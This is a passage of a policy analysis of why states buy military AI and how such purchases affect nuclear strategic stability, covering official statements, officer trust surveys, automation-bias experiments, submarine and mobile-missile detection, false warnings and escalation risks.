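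The statements about soldiers' safety and precision are less official, and both appear in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026). The one about safety comes from an article by Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The one about precision comes from an officer explaining what it would take to trust an autonomous strike system.

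| Reason | Example | Would it remain if rivals stopped buying AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of rivals | Hegseth, January 2026: "build on its lead over our adversaries" | Hardly |
| Acting faster | Hegseth, January 2026: "faster than the enemy can adapt" | Partly, because an enemy without AI also adapts |
| Handling too much data | Cotton, October 2024: "processing vast amounts of data" | Yes |
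| Doing more with fewer people and less money | Hegseth, January 2026: "more lethal and efficient" | Yes |
| Keeping soldiers out of danger | Milley and Schmidt, 2024: "soldiers could sip coffee in their offices" | Yes |
| Hitting targets more precisely | An American officer, October 2023: "precision above 95 percent accuracy" | Yes |
| Prestige | Department of War, January 2026: "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" | Partly |

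Most of these reasons would still apply if the competition ended. A general who is short of analysts, for example, would want a system that saves staff whatever China was doing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting system with twenty people and performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq War that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

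Hegseth still returns to rivalry more than any other theme, using the word "race" five times in six pages. Yet he names neither China nor Russia, and he writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. He requires the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of release. That deadline depends on when AI companies, most of them American, release their models, so it would be just as demanding if China stopped buying military AI.

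Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention saving soldiers' lives, striking more precisely or protecting civilians. He may care about all three, but he doesn't use them to justify speed.

Officials in the previous administration described the trade-off differently. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", according to Joint Base San Antonio. Hegseth now describes barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The United States had the same main rivals both times, so rivalry alone can't explain how much risk American officials say they will accept. Between the two statements, the administration changed and AI became much more capable.

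### Reasons given outside the United States

China's government presents military AI as part of a general modernisation. In March 2026 its legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for fighting built around AI. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the plan emphasises AI, autonomous systems and networked information. According to Jamestown's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces), uncrewed and intelligent warfare appears in such a plan for the first time since Xi Jinping came to power.

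National plans set priorities, but tender documents give more detail about the problem each purchase should solve. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These included requests for software to support decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. The problems these buyers wanted to solve look much like Cotton's, who had too much data to process in the time available.

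Russia's best-known reasons come from two statements by Vladimir Putin, his 2017 remark about AI and ruling the world and his 2018 justification of the Poseidon torpedo. Neither statement was about buying a particular ML system, so both are weak evidence of what Russian procurement officials want today.

Ukraine's reason is the easiest to believe, because it is fighting for survival with fewer heavy weapons than Russia. Ukrainian officials have admitted that buying quickly to meet front-line needs makes long-term procurement harder to plan, according to an essay published by SIPRI. Sweden has authorised its defence procurement agency to cooperate with the Ukrainian authorities, and other states are also watching Ukraine's methods.

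Britain, France, Japan and the United States have all published principles for using military AI responsibly. As Lushenko notes, Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that "meaningful human control" must be considered throughout a system's life. Suppliers and allies can learn from such principles what conditions a ministry sets, but they learn much less about why it wants the system.

### What nuclear commanders want from AI

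Cotton told his audience in October 2024 that Strategic Command was exploring "all possible technologies" to modernise NC3, the nuclear command network. He wanted AI to:

- sort and combine intelligence that staff still enter partly by hand;
- help leaders respond to complicated situations when time is short;
- make it easier to share information with allies.

He also said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." According to The Washington Times (2024), he had said two months earlier that American nuclear forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations, although China and Russia might not. In November he promised that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one that controls American missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*.

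Cotton acknowledged gaps in his knowledge and called for research into how errors might spread from one AI model to another, into unexpected behaviour, and into AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. Indirect influence is important because a model outside NC3 can still affect a launch decision, for example by writing the intelligence summary that a president reads before an alert arrives.

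Other nuclear powers reveal less. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, infers the aims of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France from their nuclear postures and need to replace old equipment. These states probably want AI to check possible missile launches before alerting leaders, spot launch preparations in satellite images, distinguish kinds of attack, and compare possible responses. All but Russia have joined official statements that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Russian experts broadly agree. Saltini concedes that some of this analysis is speculative because most information about nuclear command, control and communications is secret.

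Hegseth wants speed so that American forces can act before an enemy adapts. But supporters of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) want software to work faster so that people have more time to think. Sarah Mineiro, a consultant, made this case in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), organised by CSIS, an American think tank. A land-based missile takes roughly 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and software that quickly worked out its flight path would leave the president more of that time to decide.

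Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts need ten minutes to work out what the sensors have detected and software needs two, so the president gains eight minutes. If advisers take five minutes to check the software's answer, the gain falls to three. Skipping the check would keep all eight, but the president would be considering an unverified answer.

Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3 except to release nuclear weapons automatically without human supervision, a position she admitted exaggerating a little for the debate. She pointed out that missile-warning sensors and the systems that assess attacks already use AI. Her opponent, Paul Scharre of CNAS, accepted using AI to design computer chips for the nuclear forces but objected to using it in anything that informs the decision to use nuclear weapons, because a system could seem reliable for years of peace and then fail in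 a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

Scharre's example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction, relying on knowledge that was not in the warning. He reasoned that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellites were new and that new technology often breaks.

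They disagree about where a decision begins. Cotton's limit covers the final choice, but the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 also made the final choice. A president could likewise keep full authority over a launch and still act on a machine's mistake. The limits nuclear commanders say they will put on AI therefore still allow many of the uses that worry Scharre.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

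Cotton was speaking to people who build and run military networks. He asked them for continued investment, easier access to data and quicker approval of new systems, and joked that he was always recruiting. He also had rivals in mind, saying that technological superiority helps deter adversaries by creating uncertainty in their calculations. He offered allies systems that work together and present a united front.

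He may have believed what he said. But a commander who thinks that a reputation for good technology deters attack has a reason not to dwell on its faults in public. Budget requests create a similar pressure, because they are probably easier to defend by citing a dangerous rival than by citing time saved for clerks. Hegseth's strategy also has a classified annex, so the published reasons are incomplete.

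Counting how often a reason appears doesn't solve the problem, since officials repeat their superiors. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, writes in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that leaders must "dismantle barriers" and that AI is essential to American dominance in air and space. The document draws its authority partly from Hegseth's strategy and uses much of the same language. It shows that the Air Force received the message, but adds little independent evidence of why anyone is buying these systems.

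Purchases are harder to fake than speeches. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 1,222 of which (78 per cent) won only one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties are still the leading contractors.

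The large number of single awards could mean that the PLA is trying out many different products. That would fit the broad range of its requests better than a rush to field a few decisive weapons would. The number could also just reflect how many Chinese companies want military work. Published notices leave out secret purchases, and a contract doesn't show that a system reached the troops or that anyone shortened its trials.

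Public displays are even less reliable. A government chooses what to show, so a parade is better evidence of the impression it wants to make than of its priorities. At its September 2025 parade, China emphasized uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The tenders also cover less visually striking work, such as cyber defence and tracking ships.

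The American military's AI projects suggest a mixture of motives. Of the seven leading projects in Hegseth's strategy, three are for fighting, two for intelligence and two for general use across the department. One of the general projects is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Most of them will presumably use the models for ordinary office work, which would be worth doing even if the United States had no rival. Another project, which is supposed to turn intelligence about an enemy into new weapons "in hours not years", would make little sense without a rival.

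The players in the Atlantic Council's procurement games gave two of the same reasons, fear of falling behind and the cost of existing forces, but they too had to justify their spending to a panel.

### What senior officers say they would trust

An anonymous survey removes some of these pressures, because officers answering it don't have to defend a budget or impress a rival. In October 2023 Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, gives the sample as nearly 100 good responses. It was a convenience sample, made up of officers who were within reach rather than randomly selected.

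Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. A computer randomly varied the details, including the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust from one to five, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average rating for descriptions that included each detail.

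| Detail in the description | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Control shared between a person and the machine | 0.68 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| American regulation | 0.66 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths affected trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest, nearly three times the difference between moderate and maximum precision. Several officers said they compared the civilians killed with the soldiers saved. One would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved "at least as many US soldiers". Full autonomy was especially unpopular in systems used for strikes.

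Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but the results can also be read more favourably. On average, these officers leaned slightly towards trusting even a fully autonomous system. In the table, only the description with the most civilian deaths scored below 0.5, the midpoint of the scale.

Whether China, Russia or a friendly country had adopted the same technology made no detectable difference to the officers. This counts against the idea that fear of a rival makes people accept risk, since Hegseth's main argument for speed seems to have had no effect on them. Some even trusted a technology less if China had it, because China might also have learned how to defeat it.

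This result is weaker than it looks, because every description was set in a war against a peer adversary, so no officer considered the technology without a rival. The sample of about 100 people may also have been too small to reveal a small effect. And trusting a system is different from buying it, since an officer might distrust a weapon but still want it because the enemy has one.

Ordinary people may be easier to influence in this way. Lushenko cites an experiment that Horowitz published in 2016, in which international competition could increase public support for fully autonomous weapons. Support also rose when the weapons protected soldiers. In a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, the tendency to make errors changed Americans' support more than any other factor, and hitting the wrong target reduced it most. Voters who react to both rivals and errors could push a government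 to buy these weapons or to reject them, depending on which they hear about first.

None of these studies measures how much uncertainty buyers would accept before they know how a system performs, which matters particularly for risky systems. Lushenko told the officers how precise each technology was and how many people it had killed, but a buyer who fields a system early doesn't know either. The survey shows that officers dislike bad results once they know about them.

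### Who follows a machine's bad advice

Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the wings and tails of aircraft in pictures to judge whether they belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. A computer randomly set whether the advice was right.

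Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians had done the same task in 2022, in Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the easier rounds, the cadets changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

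So the cadets showed about half as much automation bias, but they were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, although some participants may have been sure of their first answer. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it.

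West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain why they showed less automation bias than the civilians. They can't prove it, because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Somebody who can't do the task has little basis for overruling the machine. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but a gap that large is hard to correct for statistically.

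Knowledge of AI does seem to matter in the wider public. In the survey of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which beginners are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. Reliable automation may also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

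The most useful result for procurement is the effect of telling people that the adviser had been tested. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases after reading the first description and 4.6 per cent after the second. The description made little difference to the young civilians, but people in the full public sample were also readier to change their answers after reading the first one.

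Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, and normally it would be. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, because chance determined whether its advice was correct. The cadets relied on a statement about testing that they couldn't check. Officers in the field usually have to do the same, so if a ministry cuts its trials short and still describes a system as thoroughly tested, the officers' training will lead them to trust it too much.

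## How do these purchases strengthen or weaken strategic stability?

Officers who trust a poorly tested system too much may lose a battle because of it. The system's effect on strategic stability, however, depends on how a nuclear-armed rival responds to it, and a system that works well can do more harm than one that fails. Software that reliably finds submarines could convince the rival that it is about to lose its deterrent, which is more dangerous than a navy wasting time because its software mistakes whales for submarines.

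The same product can also either strengthen or weaken stability, depending on who uses it. A program that recognises missile launchers in satellite pictures threatens a rival state when targeting staff use it, but can reassure that state when arms inspectors do. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the level of risk depends on what role people keep, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

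### Finding submarines

Navies are buying undersea sensors, uncrewed vehicles and software that combines their data. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, until no state can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear first strike.

Suppose a state's whole nuclear force is four submarines at sea. A rival has the same independent chance of finding each one, and it sinks every submarine it finds. The last column of the table returns to the earlier example, in which a state loses 100 if it waits and is attacked, and 98 if it strikes first and the other side can retaliate. In this case, the state that strikes first loses nothing if it sinks all four submarines.

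| Chance of finding each submarine | All four found | At least one survives | Striking first looks better if the chance of an imminent attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 59% | 58% |

A navy with a 50 per cent chance of finding each of four submarines would still face retaliation 94 times in 100. The deterrent stays strong until detection becomes very good, then weakens quickly. If the chance of finding each submarine rises to 80 per cent, an attack would still probably fail, but a frightened leader would need much less evidence of a coming attack before gambling on striking first. The submarines' owner could respond by doubling its fleet to eight, which would cut the chance of losing every submarine from 41 to 17 per cent. That would help crisis stability but would also mean an arms race.

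The multiplication behind these figures is valid only if finding one submarine makes it no easier to find the others. This was not true of the Soviet fleet during the Cold War. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the US navy knew which Soviet missile submarines were in port and had an attack submarine following each of those at sea. The American submarines were quieter and could pick up their targets as they left harbour, so the same two advantages exposed the whole Soviet force.

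A noisy part in a shared design or a broken code could have the same effect today. Such common weaknesses matter most to the fleets that seem safest. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a common weakness reveals all four submarines, the 0.01 per cent in the first row becomes 5 per cent, about 500 times as high, while the 41 per cent in the last row rises only to 44 per cent.

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or to gain a similar one over China. Both countries are making their submarines quieter and can keep them in defended waters near home. A hunter that cannot start at the harbour has to search, and a moving submarine may enter an area already searched. In the usual model of random search, the chance of finding it within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to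 sweep the whole area once. That chance is 63 per cent after one sweep's worth of searching and 95 per cent after three. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all four submarines, a navy would need about 4.4 sweeps' worth of effort against each, and would have to keep tracking those it had found while it looked for the rest.

False alarms also make the task harder. Sensor software may have to check thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound comes from a submarine. If engineers make it more sensitive so that it misses fewer real targets, it produces more false alarms. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. Better ML can raise that limit but can't remove it, because much of the noise comes from the sea.

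The same purchases also help the side hiding its submarines. It is easier to install and maintain sensors near one's own coast than near a distant rival's. If, in any hour, the defenders are three times as likely to detect the hunter as the hunter is to detect the submarine, they will detect the hunter first three times out of four. A submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly sensors on the seabed, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing". For these reasons, Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them for at least the next twenty years.

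*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), offers a thought experiment that would upset this forecast. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, navies would have a century's worth of progress by 2040. Sensing would then be about fifty years ahead of what the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines would otherwise have faced at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold rate rather than derive it, and AI could also speed up work on quieting and decoys. But even a temporary lead for the searcher would be dangerous, because a navy keeps a hull for decades while its rival can change software in a day.

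### Finding mobile missiles

Like submarines, missiles carried on lorries survive by moving, but satellites can observe the roads they use. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that efforts to find these launchers are giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces. A paper from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, treats it as unsurprising that AI is already used in the search.

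Cost used to be the main obstacle to continuous surveillance by satellite. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but in 2007 American budget analysts estimated that designing and building 21 radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that a Finnish company, ICEYE, now has 18 small radar satellites in orbit that cost $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the larger satellites would have covered, but a constellation of hundreds or thousands could provide continuous coverage.

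The attacker then has to pick out the launchers from other traffic. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistakes only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. An attacker looking for 50 launchers would have about 5,000 false targets, more than the 3,700 warheads in the American arsenal. A second look would remove most of the errors if they were random, but software that mistakes a lorry for a launcher once will probably do so again.

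A defender can deliberately make its missile launchers harder to distinguish from other vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Decoy radio transmitters are cheap enough to deploy by the hundred. Patterns that fool one neural network often fool others, so the defender may not need to know what software the attacker uses.

The attacker cannot practise against tricks that the defender is saving for a war. In 1991 the Patriot air-defence system failed against missiles that broke up in flight. Engineers had to change its software eleven times before it could handle them, and they would have no time to make such changes during a nuclear strike.

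Fetter and Sankaran also doubted that ML could keep improving without unsustainable amounts of computing power. That doubt has held up poorly, but their points about deception and surprise have held up better, because even a more capable recogniser has to work the first time it is used against an enemy it has not been tested against.

Even so, not every mobile missile is safe. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently, but thought the American arsenal was large enough that their survival was still not guaranteed. According to SIPRI, large, varied forces will probably remain fairly secure, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

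A tracking system can also cause harm before anyone knows whether it works. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state that fears for its launchers may fire on warning of an attack, lower its threshold for nuclear use or authorise commanders in the field to launch. Each step protects the state's ability to retaliate but leaves less room to correct a mistake. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous.

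Satellites can strengthen stability by letting states see what their rivals have deployed, so that they rely less on fearful guesses. Small satellites also make nuclear command networks harder to destroy. With 30,000 communication satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, so an enemy would gain little by shooting down a few. The large satellites that now carry American nuclear orders are far fewer.

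### False warnings

An early-warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would therefore signal a real attack.

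Even this is generous to the system, because a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 means an attack every 27 years on average. If the daily chance were one in a million, only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. In a grave crisis, when leaders might put the chance at 1 in 100, an alarm would have a 91 per cent chance of being genuine. So leaders have most reason to believe an alarm when a false one would be most dangerous. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, since forces are moving and sensors are picking up unusual activity. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold, the 91 per cent chance would fall to 50 per cent, but leaders might not know that the rate had risen.

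Trivial causes can set off an alarm. Trinkunas and Lin retell an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a bear set off an intruder alert at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer realised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

An officer like that one, or like Stanislav Petrov in 1983, makes it much more likely that a warning that reaches the leader is genuine. If the officer rejects 19 out of 20 false alarms and passes on every real one, that likelihood is 66 per cent rather than 9 per cent. If automation bias leads the officer to reject only half of the false alarms, it falls to 17 per cent, even with the same sensors and software.

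Short decision times have the same effect, because checking takes minutes. Fetter and Sankaran consider a Russian attack on the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota. The president would have to order a launch at least nine minutes before impact to save the missiles. After ground radar confirmed the satellite warning, the president would have about 14 minutes to decide if the attack used ordinary warheads, but two minutes if it used hypersonic gliders, which fly lower and come into the radar's view later.

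Losing the radar would matter a great deal, because a second sensor is valuable if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. With the error rates given above, the probability that an attack is real would rise from 9 per cent after one alarm to 99 per cent after alarms from two independent systems. If both systems used software trained on the same simulated attacks, they might make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would add little evidence.

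ML could also improve warnings. A system that gave a false alarm on only one day in 100,000 would raise the 9 per cent to 91. Better analysis might help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis, and earlier detection from space would give them more time. But to be 95 per cent confident of such a low false-alarm rate, testers would need about 300,000 days of operation without a false alarm, or some 820 years, so they would have to rely on simulations. A ministry could still benefit from the new software by running it beside the old system and treating a warning as confirmed only when both agree.

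The same error is less dangerous in some countries than in others. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI, so they would have more time to discover an error.

### Autonomous weapons that react to each other

Two automatic systems can produce bad results together even when each does what its owner intended. The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless case from 2011, in which two Amazon booksellers used software to set their prices based on each other's. One charged slightly less than its competitor, and the other charged about 27 per cent more. The price of a book about flies passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

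The same arithmetic could apply to armed patrol boats. Suppose country A programs its uncrewed boats to answer any hostile move, such as a close approach or a warning shot, with 1.5 times as much force. Country B programs its own to answer with 0.9 times as much, hoping to calm the conflict. Each full exchange multiplies the level of force by 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, so after ten exchanges the fight is 20 times as intense as at the start. If A had chosen 1.1, the product would have been 0.99 and the clash would have slowly faded.

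Neither country can find this out by testing its own boats, because the result depends on a setting that the other keeps secret. Officers might notice in time if there were one exchange a minute, but at one a second the whole sequence would be over before anyone could intervene. If A's leaders never intended such a fight, the escalation would count as accidental, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

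This argument is theoretical, as there is no well-documented case of two states' autonomous weapons escalating a fight with each other. Real forces would run out of ammunition or reach the edge of the area their software covers. Programmers could also program the boats to withdraw after the first exchange, and a machine can obey such an order without fear or anger.

Another advantage of uncrewed weapons is that losing one kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people, because he thought it disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That restraint depended on a person having time to compare the two.

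### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Entanglement is the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, which may share missiles, bases, satellites or command networks. Russia's Iskander launcher, for example, can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A country that attacks an entangled system for ordinary military reasons may appear to be disarming its rival.

Suppose the United States has bought software that finds and ranks targets, and uses it in a war over Taiwan. The software ranks Chinese missile launchers high because they threaten American ships. Commanders approve the strikes, and within hours China has lost many launchers, some of which could have carried nuclear warheads. Fetter and Sankaran note that Beijing might mistake such strikes for the start of a disarming attack, just as Washington might fear a nuclear strike if China blinded its early-warning satellites.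 Both would be examples of inadvertent escalation. Conventional and nuclear forces were already entangled in this way, but machine learning lets a military hit more of the entangled targets before diplomats can explain why.

The same problem exists at sea. Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) describes how foreign navies could use conventional forces, including uncrewed ones, to follow Chinese missile submarines. Beijing would then have to decide how to respond to a non-nuclear threat to its nuclear forces, and might reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If it did, its rivals would have a reason to hunt the submarines harder. Stefanick cites a suggestion that the United States could limit such operations, although it would give up some advantage in a conventional war.

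The war in Ukraine has been a partial test of whether these systems lead to nuclear escalation. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons, but it has not done so. Trinkunas and Lin also find that new battlefield technology has not so far contributed to nuclear escalation.

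Ukraine's attacks on Russian bases are the best real-world evidence on entanglement, and they count against the more alarming predictions. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. An American attack on the same bases would look quite different to Moscow, because the United States could follow it with a nuclear strike.

Accurate conventional weapons can also help stability by giving leaders an alternative to nuclear weapons. Targeting software could warn planners that a launcher or satellite has a nuclear role, but only if its database were correct. Rivals try to hide some of these roles.

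### Software that rivals cannot count

In the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos and count them. A satellite picture of a drone doesn't show how well its software recognises targets, and the software may be different next week. Rivals therefore have to guess how capable it is, and they can overestimate or underestimate it.

Overrating a rival leads to arms racing. Suppose a state wants 50 missiles to survive an attack by a rival that has bought new tracking software. The state needs 56 missiles if the software can find 10 per cent of them, and 250 if it can find 80 per cent. Planners who know only that the share lies somewhere in that range may build 250 to be safe. If 56 would have been enough, the rival then sees a force more than four times as large as its software justified and has to guess what it is for.

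Underrating a rival is also dangerous because a government that dismisses its enemy's new system as hype may press on in a crisis when it should be careful, and learn how good the system is only after fighting has begun.

Even well-informed people find these judgments hard. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, and none felt able to predict how AI would affect it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described leaders as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Hype is especially hard to resist when the facts are secret, because the people who could correct it are not allowed to speak.

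Secrecy also makes bluffing easier. A state can announce that its software finds submarines, and no outsider can prove that it doesn't. Fetter and Sankaran describe a similar bluff with cyberweapons, in which a country disables part of a rival's missile defence and then claims, truthfully or not, that it could disable the rival's nuclear forces next. The bluffer may win an immediate concession, but it may also persuade the rival to buy more missiles or put its existing ones on higher alert.

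A state that wants to calm its rival will struggle to reassure it about the safety of its missile submarines. If the state cannot find the submarines, it has no convincing way to prove this, since it could easily stage a failed demonstration. If it can find them, revealing how would let the rival fix the weakness. The state could promise not to use its software against nuclear forces, but such a promise is difficult to verify, and a program bought to track ordinary warships might need only new data to track missile submarines.

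Conciliatory gestures may also become less effective. A government can pull back a few ships to show that it wants to end a crisis, but the people it hopes to reassure may see only a summary written by software. SIPRI argues that AI is better at solving puzzles, such as where a missile will land, than at working out a rival's intentions. That limitation may be shrinking, as Pruet and colleagues report that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. However, forecasting an election is easier to check and practise than judging a frightened leader's intentions.

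If AI did become good at judging intentions, it could greatly improve stability, because so much arms racing begins when states misjudge each other's intentions. Some purchases could also reassure other states by their nature. A seabed sensor that can only watch a state's own coast, for example, threatens few people. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that certain uses of new technology strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, in which one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe. Nelson thinks this is more likely when the technology spreads widely and arms control limits what weapons can do instead of how many there are.

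### How strong the evidence is for each effect

The table starts with the best-supported effect, but even for that one, nobody has shown that an ML purchase by itself brought two nuclear powers closer to war.

| Effect | Observed | Still only argued |
|---|---|---|
| False warning | False alarms in 1962 and 1983, and experiments in which people followed a machine's wrong advice | ML would make false alarms more frequent or more convincing in a nuclear warning centre |
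| Misjudging a rival's forces | American fears in the 1950s of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" | Secret software has caused a similar build-up |
| Entanglement | Drone attacks on Russian bomber bases and a warning radar, without nuclear retaliation | The same attacks by a nuclear power would lead to nuclear use |
| Exposed nuclear forces | American tracking of Soviet submarines | ML will make today's submarines and launchers as easy to follow |
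| Autonomous weapons reacting to each other | Runaway prices and similar civilian cases | Weapons would behave the same way, faster than people could stop them |

The table ranks its entries by strength of evidence, not by danger. A breakthrough in finding submarines would probably damage stability more than anything else in the table, but the technical case for expecting one soon is weak. Misjudgment ranks high because it requires only a false belief in a breakthrough.

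### The sceptics' case

Sceptics accept that these dangers exist but think secure second-strike forces protect against most of them. A leader whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether a warning is false. With such forces, losing some launchers in a conventional war is alarming but not fatal, and a rival's boasts about its software matter less. Glaser (2025) introduces a set of studies on satellites, ML, cyberweapons and quantum technology in *The end of MAD?* and concludes that America's prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war by disarming its enemy are "poor and declining". Fetter and Sankaran likewise expect technologically advanced, determined states to offset new threats to their forces.

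The sceptics are probably right that machine learning will not make a disarming strike feasible, at least against Russia, the United States and, increasingly, China. An attacker would have to find almost all of the defender's nuclear forces at once, because a single surviving submarine could retaliate. Decoys are cheap, the sea is noisy, and no government could test a disarming strike before attempting it.

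Their argument is weaker for the smaller arsenals that SIPRI worries about. It also depends on what leaders believe, because a state that wrongly thinks its submarines are exposed will behave much as if they were. Secret software makes that mistake easier. Surviving submarines are also of little use if an attack on the command network prevents them from receiving an order.

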